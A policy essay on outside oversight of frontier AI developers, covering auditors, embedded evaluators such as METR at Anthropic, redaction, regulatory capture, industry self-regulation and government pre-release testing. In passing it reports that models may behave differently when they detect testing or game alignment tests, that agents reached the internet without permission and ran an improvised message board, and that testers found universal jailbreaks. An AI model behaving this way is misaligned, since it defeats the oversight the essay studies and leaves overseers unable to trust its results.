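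Fear of lawsuits could also deter auditors, because a small firm that approves a model could face claims far larger than its fees if the model later causes a disaster. The House bill would protect licensed verification organisations from nearly all such claims. A victim could sue only over a death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence that the auditor's wilful misconduct caused it.

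This would bring more firms into the market, but it would also remove one of the main reasons for an auditor to be careful. The bill partly makes up for this: an auditor can lose its licence if a model it assessed turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. That gives auditors a strong reason to report problems in writing. It may also encourage them to list every conceivable flaw, which would make the reports less useful.

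AI auditors also lack standards to audit against. Accounting rules specify how a company should record a sale that it will be paid for next year, but no comparable rules specify how many attempts at a hacking test are enough, or how often a filter may fail. The first standard for AI evaluators, AEF-1, covers matters such as independence and conflicts of interest, but not how safe a model has to be. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the civil liberties group Center for Democracy and Technology, states that it is still very hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to measure, and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

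Detailed standards would go out of date as quickly as the fixed tests discussed earlier, and developers would train their models to meet them. But without detail, a company could look for an auditor with a lenient definition of safety. The law could set the goal, for example that a model must not give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and let an overseer update the tests several times a year.

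An auditor's tests may be misleading if a model can tell who is using it. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for examining AI models, reported in August 2026 that models behave differently depending on who appears to be asking. If an audit consists of questions that obviously come from an auditor, it could therefore give a wrong picture of how the model treats other users.

Volkswagen deliberately exploited the gap between test conditions and ordinary use. It programmed about 11 million diesel cars to run more cleanly when they detected an official emissions test. In ordinary driving, some of them produced up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road. An AI model may learn during training to behave differently when tested, even if its developer neither intends nor notices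 this.

AI auditors can run something like a road test by sending some of their questions through accounts that look like those of ordinary customers and comparing the answers with records of how the model behaves in real use. The auditors need the company's help, since it might otherwise block an account that keeps asking about nerve agents. The few employees who know which accounts belong to the auditors would have to keep that from the people who train the model and run its filters.

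## Outside evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer for months or years, with access close to an employee's. An ordinary auditor agrees on a scope, examines the evidence and leaves. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, for example, the company sent METR drafts and provided further evidence in writing and in conversation. A review like that can test the argument a company presents, but is less likely to find a problem the company never thought to mention.

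An outside evaluator who works at the company and has access to its systems can read what engineers write to each other, follow a training run in progress, and ask about an odd result the same day. Before the attack on Hugging Face, such an evaluator might have worried more about the agents' improvised message board than people who wanted to finish the test did. But OpenAI's own staff knew about the board and carried on, so an evaluator inside the company also has to recognise what matters and have someone to tell who can act on it.

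### What Anthropic agreed to

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a plan to slow AI development. In the first step, every frontier developer would give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both the training process and finished models. Later steps would limit the pace of AI, first by agreement among companies in democratic countries and then worldwide. Evaluators come first because no company will slow down for long based on a rival's promise that it cannot check.

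Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access regardless of what other companies did. The access is permanent, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei has since proposed writing embedded evaluators into law. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei wrote in his essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026).

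Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to get this access. Anthropic wants its evaluators to have expertise in frontier models, own no shares in the company and not depend on it. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Accenture is the hardest of these to call independent, because it has a commercial partnership to bring Anthropic's models to large businesses.

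The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that METR's six-person team can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk staff, on company hardware and in company offices. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the team's risk analysis. In the reports METR published in November, however, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

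No law requires a developer to host evaluators, so Anthropic could end the arrangement. METR would survive financially because it is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier companies' employees. In its *Updates*, METR reported in August 2026 that it had received about $71 million in new commitments over six months. But it uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models, and above all it needs access, without which it would have little to evaluate.

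Dismissing METR would hurt Anthropic too, because after such a public promise it would look like an attempt to hide something. This probably protects METR quite well from being dismissed over a blunt report. It is less effective at stopping a company from gradually turning down more requests.

Deep access is also a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. But if one small nonprofit has staff inside several frontier developers, a spy may find it easier to break into the nonprofit than into any of the companies.

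### OpenAI and the White House Accord

OpenAI made a promise that matched Anthropic's. In October 2026, METR published a review of OpenAI's internal monitoring. For the review, two outside researchers spent three weeks looking for weaknesses and found several new ones.

The US government also took up part of the idea. On 29 September, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal company controls, independent audits and board scrutiny.

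By Anthropic's account, the signatories pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". If that is the whole commitment, a company could meet it with one audit a year and never have an outsider work inside the company. The accord is also voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, but until it does, a signatory that backs out faces mainly embarrassment.

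### METR's report on Anthropic's pace

On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported the estimate for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the company's own use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models. Anthropic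 could decline individual requests, though it gave more access than METR had expected.

METR relied partly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

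Most of the METR team settled on "about twice" as their estimate of the speed-up for tasks that someone can specify clearly, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

This finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown, but publishing it was a weak test of METR's freedom. Amodei had said much the same in September, and investors may well like a company whose products improve quickly. METR also did most of the work before Anthropic announced employee-like access, so the report is better evidence of METR's right to publish than of the value of working inside the company.

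A companion report from the same day discusses a document in which Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version, in which the company gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

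In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version could not have compared the two texts. Outsiders with deep access are supposed to find this sort of gap, and METR was able to publish it.

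This wasn't METR's first criticism of Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion of the company's original February report, that the risk from automated research was very low, if it had seen only the evidence in that report. Other evidence led it to agree with the conclusion. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards, which is encouraging. But in each case METR ended up agreeing that the risk was low, and it has not yet told the public, days before a launch, that an Anthropic model is too dangerous to release.

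### Redaction

METR could share its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it intended the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

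Chiodo and Edwards, two critics of the embedded model, object to redaction. Anthropic's reason for it is reasonable, since publishing a technique that doubles the speed of research would help other developers move faster too. However, the same secrecy protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and Anthropic decides what to remove. Outsiders can't distinguish redactions that slow the AI race from those that spare the company embarrassment.

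The problem is worse because experts do not agree on how to judge the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent". Companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and a model with good scores on alignment tests may have learned to game them. Until AI auditors have agreed standards, as accountants do, other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it. METR's own team saw the same material and were not unanimous about the speed-up, which supports Cotra's point. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

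Someone other than the company, such as an official or a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, could receive the full report and have the power to publish any passage the company had removed for a weak reason. Redactions could also expire. A training method that gives a company an edge in November 2026 will probably no longer do so a year later, and publishing the redacted evidence then would at least let outsiders check how good METR's judgement had been.

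### Capture, and what nuclear plants do about it

Chiodo and Edwards also worry about cultural capture, in which an overseer drifts, without bribes or threats, towards serving those it oversees. Evaluators eat with the company's engineers, learn to see problems as they do and start to find their explanations reasonable.

In AI, many of the people involved know each other. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Shared beliefs about AI risk may help METR resist commercial pressure, but they also make METR and a developer's safety staff more likely to overlook the same things.

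American nuclear plants have dealt with this problem for more than 40 years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at plants in the late 1970s and extended the programme to every plant after the accident at Three Mile Island. Most sites have two or more inspectors. Federal rules give them "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to regular employees' access, and the plant must provide free office space. Plant staff may not warn each other that an inspector is coming.

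The NRC normally limits an inspector to seven years at one site. Specialists from its regional offices, who have no local friendships to protect, also inspect the plants. Inspectors cannot own shares in the companies they inspect. The industry pays most of the NRC's costs through fees, but an individual plant has no say in who inspects it.

Even so, resident inspectors missed one of the most dangerous faults in the industry's history. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the thick steel lid of the reactor. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held in the cooling water. The inspectors had known that filters inside the reactor building kept clogging, but they did not trace the clogging to the leak. The company had also given the NRC false information about the lid's condition.

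Rotation would not have fixed this, because overseers can be too sympathetic to a company without working inside it. The NRC's inspector general found that senior officials, who worked far from the plant, had let the plant run past the date they first wanted it inspected, partly to spare its owner the cost.

### Examiners inside banks

Amodei cited banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators. The Federal Reserve and other American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks year-round. These teams were in place before the 2008 financial crisis and did not prevent it.

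In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why. Beim described staff who deferred to the banks, sought consensus before acting and were afraid to speak up. One official told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." The New York Fed hired more outspoken examiners, including Carmen Segarra, whom it placed at Goldman Sachs in 2011. It fired her after seven months. Segarra said she was fired for refusing to soften a finding that the bank had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit without settling who was right. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, in which some colleagues sounded worried about antagonising the bank.

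*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, reports more favorable evidence on supervision as a whole. It compared banks of similar size that got different amounts of attention from supervisors because some were among the largest in their Federal Reserve district and others weren't. Banks that got more attention made less risky loans and had steadier results, with no loss of growth or profit. The study measured the total attention each bank received, so it doesn't isolate the effect of keeping examiners on site. All three economists worked at the New York Fed.

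METR's position at Anthropic differs from both precedents:

| | METR at Anthropic | Nuclear resident inspectors | Examiners at large banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | A nonprofit funded mainly by donations | The regulator | The regulator |
| Basis for access | The company's promise | Law | Law |
| What the public sees | Conclusions, with evidence the company may redact | Most inspection reports | Very little, since findings are confidential |
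| Power over the company | Publicity | Fines and shutdown orders, through the regulator | Fines and limits on business, through the regulator |
| Who can end their presence | The company or METR | The regulator | The regulator |

METR can tell the public more than a bank examiner can, which matters because publishing is its only power. If an examiner finds that a bank is short of capital, the regulator can order the bank to raise more without customers ever hearing about it. If METR finds a dangerous gap in Anthropic's safeguards and Anthropic disagrees, METR can only publish its findings, minus anything Anthropic removes.

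Several safeguards from banking and nuclear power would also work for AI. American law bars senior bank examiners from taking a job at a bank they oversaw until a year after they leave the regulator. AI evaluators need a similar rule, because frontier developers can offer them far more than nonprofits pay. Companies could also be barred from choosing their own evaluators. The Decoder reports that Anthropic itself has proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. The results from Gujarat suggest that taking this choice away from developers would help.

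Rotation is harder to arrange. A seven-year limit would be far too long at a company that replaces its models every few months, but evaluators need time to learn how the company works, so one or two years seems more sensible. There may also be too few people to fill the posts. Placing six evaluators at each of five developers would take 30 people, and METR lists only about 25 technical staff, who have other work to do.

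### Random safety inspections in California

Every American nuclear plant has resident inspectors, so nobody can measure what they add to safety by comparing plants with and without them. The best evidence on inspection comes from ordinary workplaces that inspectors visited only occasionally.

California's workplace safety agency picked some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson matched 409 workplaces that the agency had randomly inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that it could have picked but didn't.

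Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injury claims afterwards than the others, and the cost of their injuries was 26% lower. The researchers estimated that each inspection saved roughly $355,000 in medical bills and lost wages over five years. They found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close. This is strong evidence because the inspected workplaces were chosen at random. Agencies usually inspect after an accident, when injuries would probably fall even without an inspection.

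These inspectors arrived without warning, looked for hazards such as unguarded machines, and could fine the employer. They reduced injuries even though they didn't work inside the firm or have time to form friendships there. This suggests that a developer's safety may depend less on how long an outsider spends at the company than on whether the company can predict what the outsider will check and on the consequences of failing.

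An embedded team can easily make unpredictable checks because it already has access to the company's systems. At Anthropic, for example, it could pick a few training runs or releases at random each week, rather than those the staff suggest, and check the logs against the company's safety framework. The team could not fine the company for what it found, but a government inspector could if the law required the team to pass on its findings.

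## Industry bodies that check their own members

Rival companies could check each other through an industry body. They might be tougher overseers than an evaluator whose only power is publicity, because they understand the technology and can lose money when a competitor has an accident.

Suppose there are five developers. Each careless one causes accidents that cost every developer, itself included, an average of $300 million a year in lost customers and new regulation. Precautions would prevent the accidents but cost each company $500 million a year. A company acting alone will skip them, since it would spend $500 million to save itself $300 million. But if all five skip them, each loses $1.5 billion a year. All five would gain from a body that made everyone careful, but each could still save $200 million a year by skipping the precautions. The body therefore has to detect cheating and make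 it cost more than $200 million a year.

If the precautions cost $2 billion, the five companies would be better off without them, so even a perfectly enforced agreement between the companies would not require them. The public might still want the precautions, because much of the harm from an accident falls on people outside the companies. An industry body can at best enforce the standard that suits its members as a group.

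### The Frontier Model Forum and a planned authority

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to reduce AI risks and support industry standards, as The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023) reported. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum publishes guidance on topics such as safety frameworks and testing, and since March 2025 it has run a channel for members to warn each other. All members signed the agreement behind this channel, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

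Members can tell each other about flaws in models, such as a new way past a filter, and about attackers. They can also share what the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* calls "capabilities of concern", which include hacking, acting autonomously and helping with biological weapons. Sharing is easiest when members face a common threat. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company said they would use the Forum to exchange information about Chinese efforts to steal their technology, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026).

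The agreement is voluntary, however. When OpenAI staff saw agents reach the internet without permission in May 2026, the company could have warned the other members, but the agreement did not oblige it to. No public rule lets the Forum inspect a member, fine it or delay its models.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now want a stronger body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch one by early 2027, without government oversight. It is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies have not said how it would enforce these standards.

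Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an AI standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join FINRA, which can fine its members and ban people from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Without a similar law, an AI company could refuse to join the AI body, or leave when it disliked a decision.

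The three companies first wanted federal oversight. The journalist 李 writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but that the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry fear that the authority will become a barrier to competitors, especially open-model developers. The authority's independence is also uncertain. The working group's list of possible scientific advisers includes Paul Christiano. If chosen, he would help set standards for OpenAI while sitting on its foundation's board.

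### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a power reactor in the United States belongs to it.

About every two years, a team from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) spends roughly two weeks at each plant. Some of its members work for other utilities, so they know the job and can take good ideas back to their own plants. The team watches crews at work, tests operators in a simulator and interviews staff. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and sends a confidential report to the company's chief executive.

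In his history of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees described how its president showed the chief executives a slide with every plant's rating at a private annual meeting. The heads of the best plants were praised in front of the group, while the heads of the worst had to sit among colleagues who knew that another accident could hurt them all.

The utilities also jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Federal rules require plants to carry insurance for cleaning up after an accident, so a utility that INPO expelled could have trouble keeping its reactor open.

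Even so, peer pressure failed at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO criticized its management in private for years, and little changed. In March 1987 the federal regulator, the NRC, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president wrote to the company in January 1988 that its recovery plan did not fix the underlying management problems. The company's president and chairman left within months, and the plant restarted in 1989. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the company needed the regulator's permission to reopen the plant.

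The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the mid-1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules and stationed inspectors at every plant in those years, and there are no similar plants outside INPO for comparison. INPO's visits did not prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

### Chemical makers and Responsible Care

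American chemical companies had a similar reason to act. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favorable opinion of the industry. Its trade association created a program called Responsible Care and made it compulsory for members. The program listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for cutting pollution. Companies graded themselves each year and did not need an outside check. One of the association's board members said this approach relied on persuasion and had no force behind it.

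In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions data that plants must report to the federal government. The programme had only 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic is far more dangerous than a pound of alcohol. They then measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below what they estimated was normal for a plant of its size in its branch of the industry, so that a plant wouldn't look dirty only because it was large.

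Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the programme. Between 1990 and 1996, members also improved more slowly than non-members, although the programme promised continuous improvement. The gap was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation in companies' yearly changes. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the full period.

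The finding that members improved more slowly than other companies is less certain than the finding that membership did not help. Members might have differed from other companies in ways the data did not capture. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But that test has little statistical power because it relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990.

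Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed this problem with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They predicted a company's membership partly from conditions at its other plants. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might lead its owner to join, but should not directly change emissions at the owner's plant in Louisiana. They found no reduction in pollution from membership, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% cut in pollution per employee to a 12% increase.

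King and Lenox suggest that membership acted as a "smoke screen" because the public could no longer tell careless companies from careful ones, which gave the careless ones less reason to improve. Membership of an AI body could have the same effect if customers treat it as proof of safety.

The chemical association added peer reviews, which were not audits, in 1996. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) report in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that when campaigners contacted plants as a test in 1998, only 25% were willing and able to share information that the programme required. From 2005, members had to be certified by independent auditors.

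Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. Members may already have been taking the safety measures that paid for themselves. The auditors also certified management practices, whereas the auditors in Gujarat measured chimney emissions. A certificate that an AI company has a procedure for testing models would be similarly weak evidence that its models are safe.

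### How AI compares

The two industries differed in several ways that affect whether members will police each other:

| | Nuclear operators | Chemical makers | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from another company's accident | Stricter rules, lost public support and a share of the damages | Mainly a worse reputation | Stricter rules and a worse reputation, but perhaps new customers |
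| Number of companies | A few dozen at first | About 1,500, mostly outside the programme | A handful, in several countries |
| Competition | Weak at first, since most utilities had local monopolies | Strong | Very strong |
| Cost of falling behind the standard | Embarrassment, higher premiums, possible loss of insurance | Almost none; no expulsions by 2000 | None known at the Forum; undecided at the planned authority |
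| Regulator behind the body | The NRC, which can close a plant | Regulators who did not enforce the programme | Officials who can fine companies under some laws but do not enforce the Forum's guidance |

The main similarity between AI developers and nuclear operators is that there are few of them. AI developers do share some losses. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, increased pressure on the whole industry to agree on standards. But California sued only OpenAI, and a customer who no longer trusts OpenAI can switch to Anthropic. King and Lenox also point out that an industry can protect its shared reputation through public relations without fixing the problem.

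Competition does not necessarily ruin an industry body. Many American reactors began selling power in competitive markets around 2000, and the economist Catherine Hausman later found no sign that their safety got worse. But a reactor that shuts down for repairs can sell the same electricity afterwards, while a developer that delays an AI model may find that a rival has released a better one, as in the race model.

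The two industries differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. The Peach Bottom case suggests that the regulator was essential, because the plant ignored INPO even though INPO already had expert inspectors, few members and a shared fear of accidents. King and Lenox likewise propose that "informed outsiders" should impose penalties. An AI body could get a regulator's backing if it had to report serious failures to an official who could suspend a model.

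### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering whether the agreements have benefits. If five developers agreed not to train larger models for a year, a court might well treat that as a limit on output.

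A safety motive is a weak defence against an antitrust charge. A society of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because antitrust law does not let companies argue that competition itself is harmful. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay their introduction. The carmakers settled without admitting the charge, but the case is a good reason not to exempt every agreement that companies describe as safety work.

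Rivals have more freedom to develop tests, share warnings about hackers and write technical standards. Under a 2004 law, courts must weigh the benefits of a standards body's work against the harm to competition, and a body that registers faces smaller damages. The law covers only bodies with open and balanced procedures, and it does not protect the companies that take part. An authority run by three developers might not qualify, especially if its standards kept out makers of open models.

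Penalties carry more antitrust risk than standards. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit how far an industry can punish its own members. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their telephone links to a Texas broker without giving him a hearing. No regulator had the power to review that decision. The court later protected exchange rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission supervised. Government oversight would therefore give an AI authority protection from antitrust claims as well as more power.

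Companies can still slow down independently. Anthropic did not need a rival's consent to delay its model by six weeks, and a rival could lawfully decide to do the same. A binding agreement on pace would probably need an antitrust exemption passed by Congress. A narrow exemption could let companies agree on a delay that an official had approved, while keeping the ban on discussing prices or dividing up customers.

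### Insurers as enforcers

An insurer can enforce a standard by charging careless companies more or refusing to cover them. American insurers began inspecting steam boilers in the 1860s. Boilers exploded often enough for the insurers to learn which ones were dangerous, and an owner who wanted cover had to make repairs.

AI insurers have much less information to work with, and their prices may matter little to a frontier developer. Suppose a policy covers $1 billion of damage, and the yearly chance of a full claim is 1 in 100 for a careless developer and 1 in 500 for a careful one. Ignoring the insurer's costs, the premiums would be $10 million and $2 million. The $8 million saving is less than Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in two hours. A rich developer could also do without insurance unless the law or its customers required it.

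Insurance has more influence over nuclear operators because they also pay for each other's accidents. If the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own liability insurance, federal law makes the owner of every reactor contribute. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor. A similar law for AI could make each of five developers pay up to $10 billion towards a disaster caused by any of them. Each would then have a strong financial reason to want the other four inspected.

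The resulting $50 billion would not cover the damage from an engineered pandemic, and a developer abroad might stay out of the scheme. Careful companies would also object to paying for careless ones. They would be more likely to accept the scheme if it could inspect every member, charge careless members more and ask a regulator to stop any company that refused to improve.

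## Government testing and approval before release

At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, the industry's own inspectors had little effect until a federal regulator could keep the plant closed. A similar power over AI would let a government test a new model and block its release. The state laws described so far do not grant this power. In California, a company can publish its test results on the morning of a launch, and no official has to agree with them. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or recall a model, but the company does not need permission to release it.

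A law that requires government approval before a model is released must specify which models need review, who tests them, what standard they must meet, who decides and how a company can appeal. If the rule for selecting models is poorly chosen, officials will have to review too many harmless models or will miss a dangerous one. If the standard is vague, the official in charge can favour some companies over others, and without an appeal nobody can correct a mistake. The law also needs a deadline, because a slow review could in effect ban a model without lawmakers having voted to do so.

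### Voluntary testing in Britain and the United States

The UK's AISI was founded in 2023 and soon began testing frontier models before their release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, does similar work. Neither can block a release or require a company to take part. Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI early access to their models since 2024, and many other leading developers later agreed to do the same, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

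In a typical test, a developer gives the testers a nearly finished model, sometimes with its filters off. The testers compare its answers on dangerous biology with those of experts, test whether it can attack a simulated computer network, and look for ways to get past its safeguards, known as jailbreaks. They report their findings to the developer, which can fix problems before release.

AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers had found a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of requests, in every system they had tried. But the time an expert needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. A rule that banned any model with a known jailbreak would ban every system AISI had tested, so an approval standard has to specify how hard a jailbreak must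 be to find and how much harm it could do.

The public sees only some of the test results. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that asked officials to design a "voluntary framework" for testing powerful models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone start a pandemic would not be covered.

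Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order states that it does not authorise any licensing requirement. It also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that disagrees with the NSA cannot appeal under it.

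On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected partners, for defending computer networks. Three days later, the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using either version, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

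The officials' letter gave no specific reason, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company later learned that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the same exploit task to eight older models, including two of OpenAI's, and all of them completed it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it says CAISI's researchers also tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

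The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, ending a 19-day interruption. It had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. DW reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited the company's agreement to look for security risks and deal with them.

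Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. The government was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether officials were worried about hacking or wanted to hurt the company. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe models, but wants a law to set a fair and open process for using it. If officials had published a standard beforehand, Anthropic could have tested Fable 5 against it before launch, and customers would have avoided an abrupt shutdown.

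### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. If so, officials had similar concerns about models from two rival companies, which is some evidence against the theory that they had singled out Anthropic.

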